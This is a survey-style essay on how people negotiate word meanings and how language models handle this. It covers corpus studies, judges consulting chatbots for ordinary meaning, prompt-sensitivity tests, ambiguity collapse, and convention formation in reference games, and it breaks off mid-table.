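The formalisation also covers only moves that the other speaker accepts. It has no operation for the concession in the waffle dispute, where the first user withdrew the condition about height without claiming that waffles are flat. Noble and colleagues' proposed model can represent this because it records whether each speaker currently accepts, rejects or questions each proposed definition or example. A definition or example becomes part of the shared meaning only if all the speakers accept it. The argument about Messi produces no shared definition of "long range" because neither user accepts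 the other's proposal.

This is close to Brandom's scorekeeping, but it leaves out entitlement, so the record does not show whether a speaker accepted a definition for a good reason. A test of participation would have to add that information.

### The NeWMe corpus

The group's corpus, also called NeWMe (for "Negotiating Word Meaning"), was the only annotated collection of these negotiations when Garí Soler and colleagues ran their experiment in 2025. It draws on American phone calls, on the British National Corpus, which includes conversations, interviews and lectures, and on ChangeMyView. Its creators searched these sources for 30 patterns typical of indicators, such as "What do you mean by" and "This is not", and for utterances that repeat the previous speaker's words as a question. Two expert annotators then labelled each candidate and marked any trigger, indicator and negotiation. They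 agreed in an estimated 86% to 96% of cases in the portion used to check their work.

The search produced nearly 7,800 candidates, most of which did not concern the meaning of a word. The annotators found 404 full negotiations and 203 failed attempts to start one. In another 42 cases, speakers asked about a word they had used themselves, as a teacher might, and in 12 the word came from outside the conversation, such as "tortellini" on a canteen menu. The annotators also marked 201 similar-looking exchanges, mostly requests to clarify a whole statement.

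Excluding the two smaller groups, about a third of attempts to open a negotiation failed. In one, a user asked an opponent whether they knew what they meant by "unscientific", but the opponent ignored the question and demanded a one-word answer to a different one. People evidently decline many challenges to their words, so a model that ignores one is not doing anything unusual.

*Le corpus NeWMe* (Garí Soler, Myrendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that non-understanding is more common in the spoken material and disagreement dominates online. In a preliminary count by Larsson and Myrendal of 2,857 candidates from the spoken part of the British National Corpus, 121 were negotiations that started from non-understanding and only six started from disagreement. The search phrases affect such figures, since "what do you mean by" is a natural way to ask about an unfamiliar word and people can dispute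 a word in many other ways.

Agreement was lower in Noble and colleagues' annotation of 150 Twitter exchanges, where two annotators agreed in 71% of cases on whether an exchange was a negotiation. Corrected for chance, this gives a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is often unclear whether someone is asking what a word means or what the speaker meant by it. This ambiguity affects how to interpret any model's score on this material.

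### Recognising that a dispute has begun

A model might recognise a dispute about a word, contribute plausibly to it, or use the word differently as a result. These are separate abilities, and researchers have measured recognition most directly.

Garí Soler and colleagues tested how well language models detect indicators, which are utterances that signal a need to discuss or clarify a word's meaning. They gave the models each utterance with or without the surrounding conversation. The data consisted of 661 genuine indicators from NeWMe and 7,118 other utterances. They trained several fairly small language models on part of these data and prompted three open chat models, OLMo-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.3-70B, with a few examples. The test set contained 98 indicators among 4,410 utterances. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged utterances that are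 genuine indicators) with recall (the share of genuine indicators that are flagged) and has a maximum of 1.

| System | F1 on the test set |
|---|---|
| Best trained model (RoBERTa-large) | 0.49 |
| OLMo-2-7B, prompted | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, prompted | 0.06 |
| Search patterns alone | 0.12 |

The best model found about 54 of the 98 indicators (a recall of 0.55) and raised roughly 70 false alarms (a precision of 0.44). It detected 79% of the indicators that opened a disagreement but only 41% of those that came from non-understanding. This is probably because nearly all the disagreements were on Reddit, where people write in full sentences, while many of the other cases came from transcribed speech. The model classified only 58% of the lookalikes correctly.

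Most models did best when they saw a single sentence without the rest of the conversation. This limits their performance, because some indicators depend on context. For example, "What does this mean?" is probably a question about a word if the previous speaker has just mentioned having osteoarthritis, but not if they were describing a statue with its eyes covered.

The researchers then ran the best models on conversations in which the search patterns had matched nothing. They checked 600 utterances by hand, including 164 that the models had flagged. Only eight were genuine indicators, and the models had found four of them. One of the new phrasings was "To you, hope means inaction", a challenge to a word that uses none of the usual formulas.

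The chat models' low scores are weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026. All three models were small or mid-sized even by 2025 standards, and the researchers ran the largest in a compressed form. The scores were also low largely because indicators were rare, making up about 2% of the test set. On a smaller set where indicators made up 18%, the same models scored between 0.47 and 0.50.

The task also differs from participation, since the model only searches other people's conversations for rare events. Responding to a challenge to one's own word is easier, so an assistant could do badly at this search and still give a sensible answer when a user asks what it means by "weed".

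### Contributing moves and taking a side

Defining a word, giving an example of it and contrasting it with another are all forms of metalanguage, or language about language. In *Speaking of Language*, Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) review research on metalanguage and consider it understudied. One study they describe compared human answers to English learners' questions on internet forums with answers from GPT-3, a model from 2020. GPT-3's answers were fluent and often accurate, but some were less accurate than the highest-rated human answer. Schneider and Anastasopoulos note that nobody has repeated the comparison with today's leading models.

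Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* that in earlier tests models' explanations were often partly wrong or misleading, though the models dealt better with meaning than with grammar. In a 2024 test on sentences that refer to themselves, such as "This sentence is short", models scored at or near chance. Models have improved so much since then that these results are a poor guide to current ability. In any case, people can dispute the meaning of a word without knowing any grammatical terminology.

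Producing a definition on request also differs from using one in an argument. The user who quoted the dictionary did so because its definition left out two of the opponent's conditions. An experiment could test whether a model can use definitions this way by having it argue with a live opponent and asking judges to rate its moves against those of people in the same position. No such experiment appears to have been published, although NeWMe could supply the opening turns.

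A speaker who takes a side in a dispute over a word's meaning also has to stand by the same definition when the question is asked in another form. In *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots in English and Japanese about cases that philosophers use to study what it is to know how to do something. The chatbots gave different verdicts in the two languages and were also internally inconsistent.

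The difference between the languages is not necessarily a fault, since a bilingual person might also answer differently in each if the English and Japanese expressions differ in meaning. Mizumoto and colleagues see a conflict between two aims that developers might have for a model, applying one concept in every language and judging as the speakers of each language do. A participant could settle on either and explain the choice. The internal inconsistency is harder to defend, because a listener has no position to argue against.

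An earlier experiment in Schneider and Anastasopoulos's review gives clearer evidence of instability. Researchers asked models whether sentences in five languages were grammatical, and varied the language of the question separately from the language of the sentence. The answers depended heavily on the language of the question, even though asking about a German sentence in Korean doesn't change whether it is grammatical.

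Models can also argue both sides of a dispute. Schneider and Anastasopoulos think that when judges want to know what a legal term ordinarily means, a model is probably most useful for suggesting arguments for and against a reading. The model contributes to the dispute this way, but the judge still has to evaluate the arguments and take a side.

### Using the word differently afterwards

Larsson and Myrendal observe that a negotiated meaning may last for only one conversation, or may spread through a community and eventually enter dictionaries. An agreed definition can influence a language model's later answers in the same conversation, but it does not change the model's parameters. Unless the developer stores the conversation or trains on it, the definition does not carry over to the next user.

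The nearest evidence comes from experiments that give models explicit statements about a language and test how the models use them. Hus and Anastasopoulos found that models given a dictionary and a grammar book produced almost usable translations into English from languages with very little training data. Other researchers have since questioned whether models use the grammatical explanations. *LingGym* (2025) found that adding grammatical descriptions consistently improved models' answers about unfamiliar languages, and that larger models did much better than smaller ones. Step-by-step reasoning brought no clear benefit.

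These experiments show that a statement about language can change what a model does with that language. But the statements come from an authority, nobody disputes them, and the model has no earlier usage of its own to give up. Schneider and Anastasopoulos list thirteen questions for future research, but none is about whether a model changes its usage after losing an argument about a word.

A gardening conversation could test whether a model revises its use of a word on good grounds and keeps to the revision. The model helps a user plan a season's work and calls a certain plant a weed. The user objects, in one version because a rare butterfly feeds on the plant and in another with irritation but no reason. Much later, without mentioning the argument, the user asks for a list of weeds to pull. The model should leave the plant off the list in the first version and include it in the second. In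 a third version, the user would tell the model at the start not to call the plant a weed. The model should leave it off the list there too, so the experimenter would also have to ask the model why. A model that had been persuaded could mention the butterfly, while one that had only followed an instruction could cite only that instruction.

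## Judges who asked chatbots what a word ordinarily means

A court must decide what a disputed word means when a case depends on it. In the spring of 1886, the Nix family imported tomatoes from the West Indies to New York. The Tariff Act of 1883 taxed vegetables but let fruit in free, and Edward Hedden, who collected duties at the port, taxed the tomatoes as vegetables. The family paid under protest and sued to get the money back.

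Judge Lacombe, in *Nix v. Hedden* (1889), held that a word in a tariff takes its ordinary meaning unless it has a special sense in trade or science, and that judges decide its meaning as a matter of law. The family lost there and again in the US Supreme Court. Justice Horace Gray, in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), noted that the trial witnesses knew of no special trade meaning for "fruit" or "vegetables". The dictionaries defined a fruit as the part of a plant that contains the seed, which describes a tomato. Gray accepted that tomatoes are botanically fruit, as are cucumbers, beans and peas, but wrote that all these are vegetables "in the common language of the people", a passage quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Tomatoes Have Legally Been Vegetables Since 1893*. He also had a precedent, recounted in *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Whether the Tomato is Fruit or Vegetable* (2012), in which the Court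 held that beans were vegetables and not seeds.

All of this happened in public. The importers challenged the collector's use of a word, a higher court reviewed the answer, and Gray published his reasons. Congress could have overruled him by listing tomatoes among the fruits. The ruling settled the word's meaning for only one statute, and botanists could keep using it as before.

Gray had little evidence, however. According to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nix v. Hedden*, the Court takes the ordinary meaning of English words as something judges already know, and admits dictionaries "only as aids to the memory and understanding of the court". Judges can easily assume that everyone else uses a word the way they do. Later judges have looked for stronger evidence in large collections of text and in surveys, and in 2024 one of them consulted chatbots.

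### A trampoline and a robbery

James Snell, a contractor in Alabama, installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's yard, with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. When he was sued over a child's injury, he asked his insurer to defend him. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the word. A district court compared dictionary definitions and decided that the work was not landscaping. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the result for a different reason. Alabama law treats an insurance application as part of the policy, and Snell had denied in his application that he did any work on recreational or playground equipment.

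Judge Kevin Newsom joined that opinion and wrote a separate one about the question the court had avoided. He is a textualist, so he thinks judges should read legal texts by the ordinary meaning of their words. He had spent hours trying to define "landscaping", and dictionaries had not helped. If landscaping had to be natural, it would exclude walkways and accent lights. If it had to be decorative, it would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which Newsom had once done and thought of as landscaping. The trampoline in the photographs did not look like landscaping to him, but he distrusted that gut feeling because he could not explain it.

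A clerk for Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". It answered that the word covers changes to the visible features of land for "aesthetic or practical purposes", including paths and fences. ChatGPT was then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and said it can be. Google's Bard was more equivocal. Newsom suspected that asking the second question might have been a mistake, and his conclusion on whether such models can help interpret legal texts was "a pretty firm 'maybe'". The answers did not affect the outcome of the case.

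His second experiment came a few months later. Joseph Deleon had robbed a convenience store by pointing a gun at the cashier across the counter. The robbery took about a minute, and nothing in the record indicates that he touched the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. In *United States v. Deleon*, Judge Rosenbaum (2024) upheld the increase for a unanimous panel because the court's earlier decisions had held that leaving victims no choice but to comply counts as physical restraint.

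All three judges thought those decisions were wrong. Rosenbaum, in a concurrence that Judge Abudu joined, looked up "physically" and "restrained" separately and concluded that the restraint must involve the body. She added that "physically" would be meaningless if a threat were enough, and that the guidelines' examples are being tied, bound or locked up. Newsom agreed, but he knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, and the meaning of some phrases, such as "white noise", can't be worked out from their separate words. He therefore asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained" ten times each, in a new chat every time.

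The thirty answers varied in length and in their examples, but all described the phrase as requiring tangible force, through either bodily contact or a device. In his concurrence, Newsom compares this pattern to an ideal survey of every living speaker of American English, in which the answers would also differ in wording but share a common core. He wrote that this core is the ordinary meaning, and he concluded that the variation made the models more believable.

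The comparison is weaker than it looks, because how much a chatbot's answers vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, the software raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model has learned that 60% of speakers would apply a word to some case, and it must answer with a single "yes" or "no". The answer will be "yes" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. Ten matching answers could therefore mean that speakers agree, or that they disagree and the temperature is low. Newsom could not find out which settings the free chatbots used.

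The common core is also the part of a meaning that courts need least, since parties don't litigate clear cases such as whether handcuffs restrain people. One of Claude's ten answers listed blocking someone's path as an example of physical restraint, but Newsom did not include it in the handful of examples he drew from the answers. Yet two of the appeals courts that read the guideline broadly did so in cases where robbers blocked a victim's path or the doors.

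### Nine ways of asking the same question

Newsom asked about two expressions and did not vary his wording. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a much larger scale. It used 138 scenarios, based on real insurance contracts, from an earlier study that had asked 1,338 American native speakers of English whether the policy covered the loss. About 30 people judged each scenario. In one scenario, a policy covers car accessories and an accident damages the driver's GPS unit, so the answer depends on whether people would call the unit an accessory.

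Purushothama and colleagues put these scenarios to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 14 models with openly available parameters, ranging from the small GPT-2 to 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. They asked each question in nine ways, none of which changed what the policy covered. The basic version asked whether the person was covered, "yes or no". The others reversed the two options, asked whether the person was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the person was or was not covered, or offered two multiple-choice answers in either order.

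When asked the basic question, six of the fifteen models gave the same answer in at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, and three of those gave it in all 138. Purushothama and colleagues compare them to stopped clocks. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a scenario produced the same verdict across all nine phrasings. The larger instruction-tuned Llama model changed its rate of "covered" verdicts by 46 percentage points when the researchers asked whether it agreed that "John is not covered" instead of "John is covered".

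To compare the models with people, the researchers subtracted the probability a model gave to "not covered" from the probability it gave to "covered". They then fitted a straight line relating this difference, Δ, to the share of people who had said "covered". *R*² is the proportion of the variation in human answers that the line accounts for, and the table gives each model's best *R*² among the nine phrasings. The last column shows how often the model would match the human majority if the researchers chose the best-fitting cut-off on its probability scale, which requires already knowing the human answers.

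| Model | Scenarios with the same verdict in at least 8 of 9 phrasings | Best *R*² | Matches the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68 of 138 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama, 70 billion, instruction-tuned | 2 of 138 | 0.52 | 79% |
| Ministral, 8 billion, instruction-tuned | 19 of 138 | 0.27 | 69% |
| Llama, 8 billion, instruction-tuned | 34 of 138 | 0.20 | 67% |
| GPT-2 | 0 of 138 | 0.01 | 62% |
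| Always answering "covered" | 138 of 138 | – | 61% |

GPT-4's probabilities were also too extreme. If they had matched the human proportions, the line would have been

share saying "covered" = 0.5 + 0.5Δ,

but its slope was about 0.26. When GPT-4 was certain of "covered", the fitted line predicts that a little over 80% of people would say so too. When it was certain of "not covered", about 30% of people would still have said "covered". It was sometimes simply wrong. One policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source", and a sculptor's bathtub full of paint had leaked through her floor. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", while only 17% of people did.

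The figure of nine in 2,070 is a harsh measure. Most of the models were small, and one phrasing asked whether the model *disagreed* that someone was *not* covered, which Purushothama and colleagues admit is hard for people too. The human participants saw only one version of the question, so nobody knows how many would have passed the same test. Even without the four most troublesome phrasings, though, the models were unanimous in only a third of cases. GPT-4, by far the best of them, gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine phrasings for 125 scenarios. That is fairly steady, but a lawyer who wants the other verdict might still find a wording that produces it.

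### Newer models

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and several generations of models have replaced it. Purushothama and colleagues chose mostly models with little training beyond the initial training on text, because they wanted to test Newsom's premise that exposure to a vast amount of ordinary English is enough. Their results are evidence against that premise, but much weaker evidence about the assistants a judge would use in late 2026.

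They also describe a follow-up in which Petersen and colleagues (2026) collected new human judgments on similar material and tested GPT-5. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5 was relatively robust to changes in phrasing, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's. Schneider and Anastasopoulos add that leading commercial models can still give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question. Better training seems to have mostly fixed the instability, but not the mismatch with human judgments. The mismatch matters more, because a model that gives the same answer however a lawyer words the question can still be wrong about what people think.

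Studies of a related legal question, what counts as reasonable, are more favourable to the models. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports three experiments, on negligence, consent and the interpretation of contracts. In all three, certain models reproduced the direction of people's judgments, even where these depart from legal doctrine. For example, the models, like laypeople, read contracts more literally than legal doctrine prescribes. This is relevant to ordinary meaning because a model that had learned only from legal textbooks would have followed the doctrine. The models reproduced the sizes of the effects less accurately, and in the negligence experiment they were even more sensitive to social norms than people were.

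*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models with people on 25 questions about reasonableness. The models' typical answers often fell within the human range, but their answers varied less than people's and leaned towards the government and corporations. The models' answers were systematically higher or lower than people's on 19 questions, though extremely so on only four. On a question about detaining immigrants, a randomly chosen model answer was higher than a randomly chosen human answer about 94% of the time.

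That lean would matter in both of Newsom's cases, since one was between a contractor and an insurance company and the other between a defendant and the government. The lack of variety may matter more, because the spread of answers shows whether a word is contested, as it does when annotators disagree about a label. A court needs to know that as much as it needs to know the average answer.

### The case for asking

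Newsom's best argument is that the models learn from ordinary language. Their training text ranges from novels to comment threads, so it should show how people use a word like "landscaping" better than a few dictionary editors can. He also points out that the models are sensitive to context, inexpensive, and available to litigants as well as judges. He admits that the text leaves out speech that never reaches the internet and so may underrepresent some groups.

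The weak point in Newsom's argument is the step from learning a usage to describing it. A model may use "landscaping" just as people do and still define it badly, as many people would. Schneider and Anastasopoulos think Newsom overlooks this difference. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that models' explanations draw mostly on what people have written *about* words, in dictionaries and forums, rather than on how people use them. The *Snell* opinion offers a hint of this. ChatGPT's definition began with "altering the visible features of an area of land", and Snell's brief had quoted Wikipedia's definition of landscaping as "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". One close match proves little, but if the model was paraphrasing an encyclopedia, Newsom had unknowingly consulted another written definition rather than evidence of how people use the word.

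A model's training text also spans many years, while a legal text comes from a particular time. The witnesses in *Nix* had to testify that "fruit" and "vegetables" meant the same at the trial as in March 1883, when Congress passed the tariff. A chatbot asked for "the ordinary meaning" does not indicate whose usage it describes or from what period.

In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman use case studies to make the more modest argument that models can help courts interpret contracts. They argue that a model need not be perfectly accurate, as long as it is harder to misuse than the alternatives. Newsom similarly argues that judges rarely explain why they choose one dictionary definition over another, so a cynic can accuse them of shopping for the one they want. He published his questions and the chatbots' answers, and recommends that other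 judges do the same.

This is a fair standard, and critics of the models have not fully met it. Publishing a question does not reveal how many others a judge tried first, and the nine phrasings show how much that could matter with older models. But citing a dictionary does not reveal how many others the judge checked, either. In the most useful comparison, a study discussed by Purushothama and colleagues, Martínez used real American cases about ordinary meaning. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of items, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez concluded that models can track the lay consensus at least as well as the court does. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when. But if judges do no better, that is also a reason to hesitate before trusting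 a judge's own sense of what a word ordinarily means.

Models are therefore admissible in principle as evidence of usage, as surveys are, and current ones may well be better evidence than one judge's intuition. Somebody still has to check a model's answers against people's to find out whether it is good enough for a particular word. For an important case, it may be simpler to ask people directly, since thirty respondents per scenario were enough to show that GPT-4 was wrong about the bathtub.

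### Ambiguity collapse

When people disagree about what a word means, a survey can record the disagreement, but a chatbot often gives one fluent definition. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines "ambiguity collapse" as a model settling on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the people who would ordinarily have argued over it. The definition covers words with several distinct senses, such as "harmful", and words with unclear boundaries, such as "tall", but not words whose intended sense is clear from the context.

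People and institutions also settle on single readings, as the Supreme Court did with tomatoes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does it. Models are so cheap and widely available that a single tendency can affect a huge number of questions. Users may treat a model's polished answer as final, but a friend's opinion as something to think about. And institutions usually follow a known procedure and give reasons under named authors, so others can appeal or contradict their decisions.

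They divide the resulting risks into three levels. People may lose the chance to deliberate and to shape a contested term. They may act on a distorted concept because the model hid the alternatives or substituted its own criteria. Over time, a shared vocabulary may narrow as one reading becomes the default. The risk most relevant to courts is what they call the displacement of interpretive authority, in which the power to settle meaning passes from publicly accountable people to the companies that design and deploy models. Their examples include Newsom's experiments.

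*Deleon* fits the definition of ambiguity collapse quite well. By Rosenbaum's count, at least five other federal appeals courts require more for physical restraint than pointing a gun and giving an order. Four others apply the increase when a robber restricts someone's movement with a gun, and another weighs five factors. Newsom's common core doesn't reflect this disagreement, partly because he asked for "the ordinary meaning", which presupposes that there is only one. Schneider and Anastasopoulos favour asking models for arguments on both sides, which would be more likely to reveal the disagreement.

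But authority did not pass to the chatbots in either case. Newsom signed his opinion, printed the answers, listed his doubts and invited criticism, which researchers have since offered at length. A better example of displacement is an Iowa school district that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe. In 2023 it had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of having people review each book. Librarians and parents might disagree about whether a passage depicts a sex act, but they had no occasion to do so under the district's method. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. The comparison suggests that the harm depends less on whether the model gives a single answer than on whether anyone has to defend that answer afterwards.

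### Evidence and decisions

When a model's account of "landscaping" differs from how people use the word, the model is mistaken and the people are not. The model's answer is therefore evidence about a norm, which it can report more or less accurately, and not a vote on it. The thirty people who judged the bathtub were not voting either, since no court had agreed to follow them. But they belong to the community whose usage sets the standard, and if enough of its members started to call leaking paint an escape of water, the standard would change.

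Even if a model could establish with perfect accuracy that 55% of Alabamians would have called Snell's trampoline landscaping when he bought the policy, a court would still have to decide whether to count all Alabamians or only people who buy and sell such insurance, and whether 55% is enough. American courts commonly read an ambiguous term in an insurance policy in the policyholder's favour, so even 45% might have been enough for Snell. A court could not derive that rule from data on how people use the word, because the rule rests on an argument about who should bear the loss when a policy is unclearly drafted.

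No survey result could have changed the outcome of either case on the grounds the court used. Snell would have lost even if every speaker of English had called the trampoline landscaping, because of what he wrote in his application. Deleon lost because the court's earlier decisions bound the three judges, even though they all agreed with him about the ordinary meaning.

A textualist can answer that these are obstacles to finding the ordinary meaning, and that once they are removed, the facts about usage should decide. Newsom would presumably say this about *Deleon*, since he and Rosenbaum both wanted the full court to rehear the issue and overrule its precedents. On his view, a perfect survey would then leave judges almost nothing to decide. But the rule that ordinary meaning governs is itself a norm, which some judges defend with reasons and others dispute. Gray faced a similar choice in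 1893. He had accurate accounts of how botanists used "fruit" and how cooks and grocers used it, and he had to decide which usage the tariff should follow.

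## Reference games in which partners settle on names

Some things have no ordinary name for a judge to look up. One example is a tangram, a figure made from seven simple shapes. People may see a skater in it, or a dancer, or nothing in particular, so two people who need to talk about it have to settle on a name themselves. Psychologists use reference games to study how people do this. In these games, one player describes an item from a set and the other has to pick it out. In a repeated reference game, the same partners return to the same items several times.

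Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, had eight pairs of students do a matching task with 12 tangram figures. A screen separated the partners. The director had the figures in a particular order, and the matcher had to put an identical set in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times, with a new order each time.

On the first trial, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". On the second, the director said "the person ice skating that has two arms", and on the third still mentioned the arms. From the fourth trial on, the director said just "the ice skater". Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth.

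The matchers helped settle on the descriptions. When a director called one figure "the rabbit", the matcher hesitated, so the director added that it was asleep, with ears and a head pointing down. The matcher then accepted the description. A listener can accept a description by saying "okay" or letting the conversation continue, and can otherwise ask for more, correct the description or offer another. On the first trial, matchers asked for more detail in 36% of placements, and in only 18% did the director give one description that the matcher accepted immediately. By the sixth trial, these figures were 3% and 84%.

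### Why the result is called a pact

Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996) called such a result a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two conversation partners on how to refer to or conceive of a thing. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) recounts an experiment in which speakers called a shoe "the shoe" when there was no other shoe in the set. When the other items were shoes too, speakers needed a more specific name, such as "the pennyloafer". Later the other shoes disappeared and "the shoe" would have been enough again, but many speakers kept saying "the pennyloafer". "Agreement" is therefore a better word than "abbreviation", because speakers who only wanted the shortest adequate description would have gone back to "the shoe".

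The names are also specific to the pair that settled on them. In a 1992 experiment, when a newcomer replaced the listener after six rounds, speakers returned to long descriptions and then worked out new names with the newcomer. People who overhear a game but missed its first rounds often can't follow the short names.

*When conceptual pacts are broken* sets out two explanations of why partners reuse each other's expressions. Speakers may follow precedent, because they associate the object with the words they used before, or they may have a flexible agreement to view the object in a particular way. Precedent alone would be a regularity, whereas an agreement is closer to a norm, because a partner who suddenly drops the agreed name has done something that needs explaining. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a speaker who switches from "martini" back to the original long description,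 which may make the listener look for a further meaning. The norm applies only to the pair, so nobody else is wrong to see a different object in the figure.

*Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) studied 151 pairs and found that their pacts also carried over to tangrams they had never discussed. This suggests that the partners had come to share a way of looking at the figures as well as a list of labels.

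### From pacts to community conventions

Hawkins and colleagues propose a mathematical model of how pacts between partners turn into conventions that a community shares. A speaker in the model chooses a description *u* for an object *o* by weighing how well it will work against how long it is:

utility = (1 − *w*) log *L*(*o* | *u*, *φ*) − *w* × (number of words in *u*).

Here *φ* is the partner's private dictionary, *L* is the probability that a listener with that dictionary picks the right object, and *w* sets how much length matters. The speaker does not know *φ*, so it averages over possible dictionaries.

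Suppose a speaker wants a partner to pick the first of two figures and has two words that might describe it. The speaker thinks there is a 55% chance that the partner understands each word as intended and a 45% chance that the partner applies it to the other figure. One word alone would mislead the partner 45% of the time. Using both would mislead the partner only if both were misunderstood, which happens 20% of the time. In half of all cases the two words seem to conflict and the partner has to guess, but guessing does less harm than a confident mistake, so the speaker starts with both words. If a few successes raise the speaker's confidence in each word to 90%, one word misleads the partner only 10% of the time and two words 1% of the time, so the second word may no longer be worth the extra effort. In 1,000 simulated pairs, the average description shrank from about 1.5 words to about one.

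The step to the community comes from a second level of belief. After a series of exchanges *D*ₖ with partner *k*, the speaker updates two things at once:

P(*φ*ₖ, *Θ* | *D*ₖ) ∝ P(*D*ₖ | *φ*ₖ) P(*φ*ₖ | *Θ*) P(*Θ*),

where *Θ* stands for what the speaker expects of people in the community generally. If one partner understands "the ice skater", the speaker learns a lot about that partner and little about anyone else. If several partners in turn understand it, *Θ* shifts, and the next stranger may hear "the ice skater" from the start. A speaker with a single dictionary for everybody would never return to long descriptions with a newcomer, as people do, and one with a separate dictionary for each partner would never arrive at a convention.

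An earlier experiment fits this account, though it had only four groups of eight people. Members of each group took turns drawing concepts for one another. At first they started afresh with each new partner, but later their opening drawings increasingly resembled the ones they had settled on before.

The model's simulated speakers settle on short names without giving reasons for a name or challenging one. Uncertainty, feedback and a penalty for long messages are enough to produce this result. The same behavior in a language model would therefore not show that it had made an agreement with its partner, as the word "pact" suggests.

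### The first tests of multimodal models

*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested whether five models that accept images would shorten their descriptions over repeated rounds, as people do. Each model described four similar photographs six times to a GPT-4 listener. Without help, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus wrote longer descriptions as the game went on and kept introducing new words, while the two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVa, mostly repeated themselves.

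Hua and Artzi then tried increasingly explicit instructions. When told to shorten their messages, the three stronger models did so but kept changing the words. They behaved roughly as people do only when the prompt also told them to reuse the important words from earlier messages and to stick with a message once they could not shorten it further. Some models did better as listeners, and GPT-4's accuracy improved over the game much as people's does.

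These models are long out of date, but the result is still informative about training because they had learned from a vast amount of human conversation, in which people routinely shorten their references.

### Training on television scripts

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained models on examples from 2,000 television scripts, using software to find places where characters mention something again in fewer words. For example, a character might first say "the old lighthouse on the north shore" and later "the lighthouse". One kind of training pair trained the model to prefer the short phrase at the later mention. The other trained it to prefer the full phrase at the first mention, because nobody has yet established which lighthouse is meant. The scripts yielded 11,106 pairs for later mentions and 10,135 for first mentions.

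The researchers also added a special token that marks a repeated mention. In a first stage, the model learned where to put this token, with a penalty for changing its other predictions. In the second stage, it learned from the pairs by minimising

loss = −σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₊)) + σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₋)), with *r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)].

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y*₊ is the preferred continuation, and *y*₋ is the other one. π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred continuation more probable than the original model did, and the other continuation less probable.

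In a reference game without pictures, speakers had to describe everyday items, such as a dustpan, to GPT-4o-mini without using any part of the item's name. None of the untrained models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, became more efficient. Over six rounds, a trained version of Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 shortened its messages by 26%, from 42.1 characters to 31.0. A trained eight-billion-parameter Llama shortened them by 14%, from 48.4 to 41.6. Both trained models also became more accurate as the game went on.

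Human speakers got down to 17.3 characters. This figure excludes the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their wording. Hua and colleagues think these participants had misread the instructions as requiring a new description each time. That may well be right, but leaving them out makes people look somewhat better, because the models are compared with only the most consistent two-thirds of speakers.

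This experiment bears on Schlangen's hunch that observational data cannot teach a system to argue about words. The models were trained on observational data, the invented dialogue of television scripts, and this changed how they behaved in a game they had never played. But they learned to shorten what they say, which is much easier than learning to argue. Hua and colleagues write that people form conventions to reduce costs, whereas the models have no awareness of costs and have only learned the distribution of the data better.

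### Rewarding success, brevity or both

A second training experiment, which used no human conversations, provides the most direct evidence of what training on a measure of success does and doesn't produce. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had copies of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 play reference games with each other. Each game had four images and 20 trials, and each image came up five times. On each trial, the speaker model produced four candidate descriptions, and a listener model guessed an image from each.

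The researchers then selected the shortest candidate that had led to a correct guess and trained the speaker to prefer it over every candidate that was longer or had led to a wrong guess. They also trained some speakers to prefer candidates that worked over those that failed, regardless of length, and others to prefer shorter candidates over longer ones, regardless of success.

An invented example shows how the three rules differ. The four candidates are "person ice skating with two arms out in front", "person ice skating", "ice skater" and "figure". In the first round, only the longest works. A few rounds later, the listener has learned what the speaker means, and every candidate except "figure" works.

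| Rule | Preference in the first round | Preference a few rounds later |
|---|---|---|
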